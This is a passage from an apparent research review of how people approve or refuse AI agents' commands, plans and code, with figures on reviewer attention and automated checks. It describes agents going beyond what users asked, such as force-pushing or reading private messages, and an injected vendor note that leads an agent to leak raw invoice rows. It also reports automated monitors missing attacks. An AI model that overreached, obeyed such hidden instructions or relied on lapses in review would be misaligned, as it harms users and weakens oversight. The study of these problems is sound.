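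To test this directly, researchers would plant faults in changes made by agents and give the map to only half of the reviewers. Some faults should resemble the double refund, where the map would show that the shop now uses a different payment library, but probably not that the new library pays refunds twice.

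## Experiments with people approving the actions of AI agents

Most of the approvals an agent requests while it works are for something much smaller than a diff, such as a command, a purchase or a message. In 2026, several researchers planted harmful requests among ordinary ones of this kind and counted how many people refused the harmful ones.

### One dangerous command among many

In the largest controlled trial, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval prompt per session with one that showed a dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. A research vendor had hired the testers for a coding study. Anthropic published the results in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

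Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The margin of error for the testers' refusal rate is about two percentage points either way.

Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may include more people who click through quickly. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the command's position at random.

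Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. The share they caught at their best was still below the 20% that Turan's simulated reviewer catches at its lowest.

Besides the testers who overlooked the danger or didn't care what happened in a test environment, some may have read the command without understanding it. It would help to know how well they could read commands, but the article calls them professional testers, while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them paid developers.

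The trial also appeared in a product announcement as evidence for a decision to stop asking people, which is a reason to check what was left out. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, or how often auto mode blocked safe ones in the same sessions. Without those figures, 13.6% and 89% are only half of the comparison, because anyone can catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands.

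Outside evidence about the automated check is limited. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a pilot with Anthropic. The check missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Simon Willison, a programmer, commented on the announcement on his blog. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted independent confirmation that it protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

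### What a person adds to an automated check

A person who catches few dangerous commands could still be useful by catching ones the software misses. Anthropic doesn't discuss this, but it gives enough numbers to check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
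| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, about 5%. If either a person or auto mode could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. That would raise the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If the testers' mistakes were independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands. They refused far fewer, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder than average for people to catch. Session length doesn't explain this, because auto mode missed as many commands early in sessions as late.

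Willison gives an example of a command that could fool both a person and a model. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files with a small helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and steals data, but the command that starts it looks like routine setup, so neither would have much reason to object unless they inspected the helper itself.

The overlap is less certain than it looks in the table, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the 116 misses could come from two or three commands that many testers saw.

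Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. That advice makes sense if people who know a particular command matters read it more carefully than testers do halfway through a series of prompts. They may also have information the software lacks, for instance that a colleague is using the database. The trial didn't test either of these possibilities.

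### Everyday requests in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to getting to the airport. Eleven of the actions were part of what the user had asked for. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach:

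- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 of travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading the user's recent bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages

Each request was a short sentence in plain language, and nothing was really bought, deleted or sent. Yan had preregistered the outcomes and the main analyses.

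In one group, 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They took 142 seconds in all, or about 8 seconds a decision, which is more than enough time to read a sentence of six or seven words.

Not all of the overreach they allowed was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport, and many of them may have been glad that it offered. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Users are free to extend a task, so someone who approves an unrequested call is authorising something new and hasn't necessarily missed anything. The 59.6% is therefore a looser measure of detection than Anthropic's 13.6%, which counts commands that nobody should have approved.

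For a second group of 44 people, a language model sorted the actions beforehand. It let 8 go ahead and referred 10 to each participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Yan had told this group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each decision but blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

The remaining 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. As a result, the assistant asked them about most of the overreaching actions, and they approved 133 of the 199 they saw. Only 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

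In total, this group blocked about 40% of the overreach, roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

People who wrote rules may have approved more of their prompts partly because the strictest of them had already chosen "never", so those refusals don't appear among the prompts. But "never" rules blocked only 31 cases of overreach, and the 40% already includes those 31. Writing rules might have made people feel they had dealt with the risk, but this is a guess because Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

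The choices about private information show the problem most clearly. Every action involving private information in the scripted day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known what the assistant would request, and keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent. Before the task, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle similar examples. When participants whose rule was "ask" faced an action that matched an example they had answered "never" to, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

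Yan assigned only the first participants to groups at random. The rule-writing group was too small, so Yan then recruited more people for that group alone. Among the people recruited before that change, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action, so the later recruits didn't create the difference. But the earlier sample had only 16 rule-writers, and the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points.

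### Comparing the detection rates

One group stopped 14% of the harmful requests and the other stopped 60%. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why. A browser game is a useful third case because it had shell commands, like Anthropic's trial, and frequent harmful requests, like Yan's. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from about 40,000 plays. Players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and lost points for approving threats or blocking safe commands.

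| | Anthropic | Yan, group deciding on every action | Wauters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Commands | Plain sentences | Commands |
| Harmful share | One per session | 7 of 18 | About 34% |
| Decisions per session | Sometimes over 50 | 18 | About 10 |
| Participant's job | A coding study | Supervising the assistant | Spotting threats |
| Harmful requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | About 66% |
| Needed or safe requests refused | Not reported | 5.9% | No overall figure |

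Anthropic's testers saw just one harmful request, but that rarity probably explains only part of the gap in detection between them and Yan's participants. In the visual search experiments, making targets rare lowered detection only from 93% to 70%, a much smaller drop. Expectation may well explain some of the rest, because the game warned its players about threats, whereas Anthropic's testers didn't know that anyone was checking their approvals.

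Wording may matter too. Zhong and colleagues criticize approval prompts for showing commands rather than their effects on files, whereas almost anyone can understand what "Read your private messages" would do. But the players of the game caught about two thirds of the threats while reading commands, so technical wording alone can't explain a detection rate as low as 14%. Many of the players probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the game had attracted interest. Plain language could make much more difference for people who can't read commands.

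The type of harm also differed. Yan's participants were deciding about what looked like their own money and messages, and could refuse simply because they disliked the idea. The testers had to recognise technical damage to a project that wasn't theirs. They also had coding to do, whereas Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant.

Session length probably explains the least, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on, when they may have answered no more prompts than Yan's participants.

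All of these remain hypotheses, because no study has varied them together. An experimenter could show the same harmful actions as commands to some people and as plain sentences to others, and make them rare for half of each group. The rare condition would require many sessions, since someone who sees one harmful request in fifty prompts provides only one useful observation per session.

Anthropic's trial is probably the closest to ordinary use in how rare harmful requests were. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI of 720 agent actions that would each have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer denied 7 of them, about 1%, and those 7 were not necessarily all harmful.

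When harmful requests are that rare, wrong refusals matter a great deal. Suppose Yan's participants kept their refusal rates while answering 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. They would refuse 6 of the harmful requests and approve 4, but they would also refuse 58 that the task needed. After a few days of refusing about ten times as many useful actions as harmful ones, most people would probably start approving more requests.

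### Showing what an action would do

Sometimes even an attentive reader can't tell from the approval prompt that an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal. Sending the file is forbidden only because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

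Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. The shortest version briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and it highlighted the steps that supported this. Participants still had to judge whether the action was allowed.

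| Version | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them reduced forbidden approvals by about 8 percentage points more, but this further gain is uncertain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the data are compatible with anything from 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues also didn't register their analyses in advance. The last version saved about five seconds compared with the log.

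The short prompt's result is also relevant to the comparison between Anthropic and Yan. People who saw the short prompt approved more than half of the forbidden requests, even though half of all requests were forbidden. Frequent threats may keep people alert, but even alert people can't notice a fact that isn't on the screen.

Something similar happened in the game that Wauters describes. Three of its dangerous commands looked like ordinary `npm run` commands but started harmful scripts. A log just above the prompt showed what each script contained. Players still approved these three commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other commands that leaked data or ran untrusted code. Many players evidently didn't connect the log with the command. For the payment library, a prompt organised by consequence could state that `npm test` will run a script the agent has just edited.

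The consequence version raised detection by 31 percentage points over the short prompt but took 17 seconds longer. With the earlier assumptions (one request in a thousand is harmful, each harmful one costs $5,000 and time is worth $100 an hour), the extra detection is worth $1.54 per request and the extra time costs 47 cents, leaving a benefit of $1.07. But people also refused more permitted requests, and that benefit disappears if each additional wrong refusal wastes more than about 11 minutes. These rates come from an experiment with very frequent violations, so the balance in real use could be quite different.

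The consequence statements also need to be correct, as they all were in the experiment with volunteers. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software meant to produce such statements. It flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions, reported that it lacked evidence about six, and missed seven. People who see a clear statement of an action's consequences may be less inclined to search the log for anything the statement omits, much as readers of the phone contract's key points did worse on the rest of the contract. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong statements.

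The same software was more effective when it could block actions by itself. In a test with two agents and hidden malicious instructions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs without blocking and in 6 of 120 with it. Blocking also reduced the number of harmless tasks this agent completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

### Finished tasks and false confidence

Agents also present finished work, and the person has to decide whether to believe the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and displays a record of its steps.

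In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures are rough. Participants' comments help explain them, since several people who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's overall process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, so people won't find that kind of mistake by approving the plan or skimming a summary of it.

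For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the agent's ordinary record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. New participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Two answers in each set were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, the new interface cut the average time from 271 to 230 seconds. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48).

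The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain of two additional correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record but accepted with the new one.

Confidence changed more than accuracy did. With the ordinary record, people rated their confidence at an average of 3.6 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.0 when they accepted a right one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so people no longer felt less sure when they were making a mistake. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the change is worrying in a tool meant to help people check answers.

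The interface put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log. The consequence display relied on a separate record of what the agent had actually done. This difference between the interfaces could explain the different results, although the tasks and participants differed too.

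Programmers can be overconfident even when they can see the code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly broken, or silently defective, meaning that it contained a defect but passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. The double refund in the payment library would be a silent defect, because the automated tests pass.

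### When to ask

An agent that asks for confirmation only at the end may spend many steps building on an early mistake, while one that asks after every step saves its user little effort. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when an agent should ask so that a task takes the least time. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are right. If the person finds a mistake at step 2 only after step 10, the agent has to redo nine steps, compared with two if the person finds it after step 3.

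In simplified notation, suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [d(m − i) + f + r(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m between i + 1 and j where the first error could occur. The other terms are these:

- c is the time the person takes to confirm the result so far.
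- d is the time to inspect one step when searching for an error.
- f is the time to explain the correction.
- r is the time the agent takes to redo one step.
- V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish from step x.

A program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the j with the smallest T for each starting point. In one example with five steps, the first two each have a 70% chance of being right and the others 85% or 90%. Once the person has confirmed step 1, the best schedule is to ask after steps 2, 3 and 5. An unreliable step needs to be checked immediately, but more reliable steps can be checked together.

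Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules on 48 people using simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with asking only at the end, the calculated schedule reduced the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late. The simulated agents got between 87.5% and 93% of their steps right. With a more accurate agent, people would need to make fewer checks and would gain less from scheduling them well.

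The experiment measured time, not missed harm, and the model optimistically assumes that a person who checks will always notice an error. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs, and Grunde-McLaughlin's participants missed almost half of the wrong answers. Missing an error at an intermediate check could also make it harder to find later, because once a check finds no error, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and directs later searches only to the steps after it.

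The formula also measures only time, so an email sent to the wrong person counts as no worse than a wrong item in a shopping basket if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an agent should always ask before a high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

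## Records of what people approve in everyday use

Logs of everyday use record people approving commands on their own computers and code for their own employers, so mistakes have real consequences and nobody is trying to please a researcher. But the logs don't show which requests were harmful.

### What an approval rate can show

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those and approves the other 99%. Someone who refuses 1% of requests at random, without looking at any of them, also approves 99% but catches only 1% of the harmful ones.

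More generally, let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The share of all requests that the reviewer refuses, r, is then

r = b × d + (1 − b) × f

A log usually gives r and leaves the other three unknown, but d can't be higher than r ÷ b. If 10% of requests are harmful and a reviewer refuses 3% of all requests, they catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, a reviewer with the same refusal rate could be catching all of them or none. An approval rate can therefore show that a reviewer is careless only when harmful requests are common.

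Refusals are hard to interpret too. If one request in a thousand is harmful and a person refuses 3% of requests, at least 29 of every 30 refusals are of harmless requests. The person may have refused those because the agent picked the wrong file or because they changed their mind.

Approval counts alone don't show how often people catch errors in everyday work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends also recording how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how well they did in a sample of reviews. It further recommends planting proposals that contain a serious error and blocking them before they take effect, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images. None of the records below include such a test.

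### Licence agreements and browser warnings

Logs are more useful for finding out whether people opened a text, because that question doesn't involve a base rate. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. Even if every visitor counts as a shopper, fewer than 100 people opened one.

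In the European Commission's mock shops, almost one person in ten opened the terms, so that experiment probably overstated how much people read.

Bakos and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since reaching them takes only a click. They also doubt that a few careful readers of software licences protect everyone else. In theory, sellers who want the careful readers as customers have to offer fair terms to all, but hardly anyone reads these licences carefully.

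People heed some browser warnings much more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Certificate warnings appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity, and people continued past a third of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

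False alarms could explain why people heeded malware warnings more often than certificate warnings. A certificate warning often means only that a site's owner has set something up badly, whereas a malware warning is usually right. But false alarms don't explain why people responded so differently to the same kind of warning in the two browsers. Akhawe and Felt point to differences in the browsers' design. Continuing took more clicks in Firefox, and Firefox could remember an exception, so people saw fewer repeat warnings. The browsers also had different users, so we can't tell from the records how much each of these differences mattered.

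*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes how Felt and other colleagues later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. Many more people turned back, but the researchers failed in their other aim of making people understand the warning, so a refusal can be as uninformed as an approval.

An agent's prompts are frequent and nearly always concern harmless actions, so they resemble certificate warnings more than malware warnings. The browser records suggest that people would take a prompt more seriously if it appeared only when something was probably wrong.

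### Permission prompts and plans

Anthropic reported in an early article that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer mistakes. The people using it also changed, and Anthropic says their number doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this. Anthropic's trial, in which 1,053 testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, is much better evidence of inattention.

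Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely, and they probably do, since hardly anyone would reject that many without looking at them. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a prompt to run `npm test` does. A plan may contain a dozen choices, and someone who dislikes one of them can reject the plan to get a better version, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

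The two rejection rates therefore can't show that people are better at catching harm in plans, but they do suggest that people will engage with a longer text under some conditions. A plan is in prose, concerns what the person wants, and comes before the agent has done any work. The programmer with the payment library might have objected to a plan that mentioned refunds, even if they would never have found the relevant line in the diff.

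### Rules that replace prompts

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that starts with `python`. A Python program can delete files, send data to another computer or start other commands, so Anthropic considers such rules practically the same as allowing everything. If a user with this rule refuses a command to delete a folder, the agent could still delete it with a Python script without asking.

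A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. At some point, 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

People in Yan's experiment wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas Claude Code users often write theirs after many prompts. Anthropic says many users set up blanket rules for convenience. The software treats everything such a rule allows as approved, but someone who adds one to stop being asked about a test script probably doesn't mean to approve everything Python can do.

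These rules remove many routine prompts, so the remaining ones should be riskier on average. People who would have approved everything are also more likely to turn prompts off, which removes their approvals from the figures. Both effects should have raised the refusal rate, but it fell. Something else must have outweighed them, such as an agent that made fewer bad requests or less attention from the people who still saw prompts.

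### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare how much harm occurred with and without manual approval. In May and June 2026, its safety system flagged some Claude Code sessions for review, and a model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Anthropic used only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. It classed harm as serious if the damage was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

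According to Anthropic, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and they are hard to compare because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 63 with serious harm in each group. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although serious harm was equally common in both groups. If it flagged auto mode sessions less readily, the real gap would be larger than it looks.

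Users also chose which mode to work in. A programmer changing a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was risky, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if people reviewed commands just as well as auto mode did.

Part of the gap between manual sessions and auto mode may come from commands people had allowed in advance, rather than from prompts they failed to read. In a manual session, a standing rule like `Bash(python:*)` lets commands run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest rules and checks those commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone saw a prompt for each harmful action.

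In an earlier test, Anthropic ran auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its users wanted, identified because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code.

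Users have an advantage in judging whether an instruction authorises an action, because they know what they meant. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It has since strengthened the check, but the concession still matters when comparing auto mode with manual approval, because the averages include both careful users and people who never look.

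### What experienced users do

Experienced Claude Code users approve its actions automatically more often than newer users do. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

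An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, since it usually means someone was following the work. But some of the increase in interruptions would occur even if experienced users were no more attentive. Users who have turned prompts off can object only by interrupting, while those who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can say "no" at the next prompt. The increase is also modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

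The figures also do not show that experience caused the change. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked prompts from the start.

Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same breakdown holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Interrupting works well when an agent is spending ten minutes on the wrong file, but it is little help when a command deletes a database in a second.

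In the other products that companies build on its models, Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder tasks. They appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The work people supervise least closely is therefore probably also the hardest to understand afterwards.

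### A company that doubled its output

Prompts and interruptions concern an agent's work in progress. For finished code, the most detailed record comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

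The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
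| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Silent approvals, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. Because there were many more pull requests, the median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals a month, while still writing comments in about three reviews a month.

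This suggests that each reviewer commented about as much as before, but across more code. Although only a fifth of pull requests received comments, there were three times as many pull requests, so the total number of commented reviews still rose. The larger number of reviewers accounts for most of that increase. This is consistent with Naito's proposal that each person has a roughly fixed amount of time for careful reading.

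Reviewers may have read the code they approved silently, since a correct 35-line change may need no comment. But the median reviewer was handling twice as many silent approvals, and the changes were larger. Unless reviewers found a lot of extra time, the average silent approval must have involved less reading.

The company also didn't get faster at careful review. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to completion, and in 2026 they took at least 73. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by routing work past human reviewers. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

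Reviewers seem to have given AI's work at least as much attention as other work. After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as created by AI received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They were about as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer from the first review to the end. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Zhong, Noei and colleagues, who studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on code generated by AI. At the company, the number of rounds was about the same for AI's pull requests as for others.

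The label makes this comparison uncertain. Developers may have given AI the more complicated changes, or the safer ones. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had the label, so there were few unlabeled ones to compare them with. The main change at the company was in the amount of code to review, which affected everyone's pull requests.

### What flat reverts can show

In a study by He and colleagues, the share of code that reviewers commented on halved, but the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. If reviewers had been catching many serious faults, one would expect reverts to become more common as they commented on less of the code.

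This is reasonable evidence that the code did not suddenly get much worse, because people tend to notice faults that break a product immediately, and undoing the change is often the quickest fix. Either reviewers' comments had seldom prevented such faults, or automated reviews and tests caught enough of them to compensate.

Flat reverts show much less about faults that stay hidden. A revert appears in the records only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. A shop might pay double refunds for months before anyone noticed. Even then, the programmer would probably correct the refund code instead of going back to the old payment library. Agents can also make corrections so quick to write that programmers have less reason to undo a change, so reverts could stay flat while faults increased.

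The company's records contain a hint of this. At the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra work may have fixed old defects that nobody had had time for, or new ones in AI-written code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no records of reported defects.

Researchers checked what developers worked on in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled pull request. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But this check doesn't link a fix to the faulty code, and it misses fixes by other people and faults that take longer to appear.

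Reverts also can't show whether the person who approved a change understood it.

### Who reviews changes in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their review records, so researchers can compare thousands of them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects on GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61%, only automated reviews for 23%, and some sign of human involvement for 16%.

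In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with human authors, people visibly took part in reviewing the two groups' pull requests about as often (30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people). Their counts imply that the rate for agents' pull requests in the remaining repositories was only about 10%, so the low overall figure depends largely on which projects the agents were working in.

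Duma and colleagues also counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, because they could not identify silent approvals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of pull requests at the end of the period studied but left written comments on only 21%. The open-source figures could be similarly far below the true rates.

The content of the comments differed more than the overall rates. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. Such an instruction is weaker evidence of review than a comment on the code itself, because the person who wrote it may have read only the error message.

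Bodkin and colleagues counted formal reviews, including those without comments, in open-source AI projects and found much higher rates. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use and, depending on the month, 62% to 79% of changes with detectable AI use. But this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors, so a few projects with very many changes may account for it. Some of the code counted as human must also come from AI, because many AI tools leave no trace.

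Reviewers came to write fewer comments per line on code changes both with and without detectable AI. In early 2024, they wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found 1.8 for changes without detectable AI and 1.4 for changes with it.

Review fell most among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts produced about 5% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to 20%.

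Totals calculated from the monthly counts that Bodkin and colleagues publish show that the share of all merged changes with a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Excluding the 42 accounts, the share was 77% in both periods.

It's unclear how worrying the unreviewed changes are. Bodkin and colleagues identified the high-volume accounts only by how much they submitted, so some may be agents writing new features while others make routine updates that hardly need a reader. The mix of projects also changed. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed about 40% of these accounts' changes. Researchers would have to check a sample of the unreviewed changes for faults to find out whether someone should have read them.

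## What developers say about how they review and approve

A log can show that someone approved a change within ten seconds, but not whether they had a deadline, trusted the author or had already tested the code. Researchers have to ask. The developers' answers may be unreliable, because most know they are expected to read carefully and few remember accurately how carefully they did.

### Claimed and observed reading

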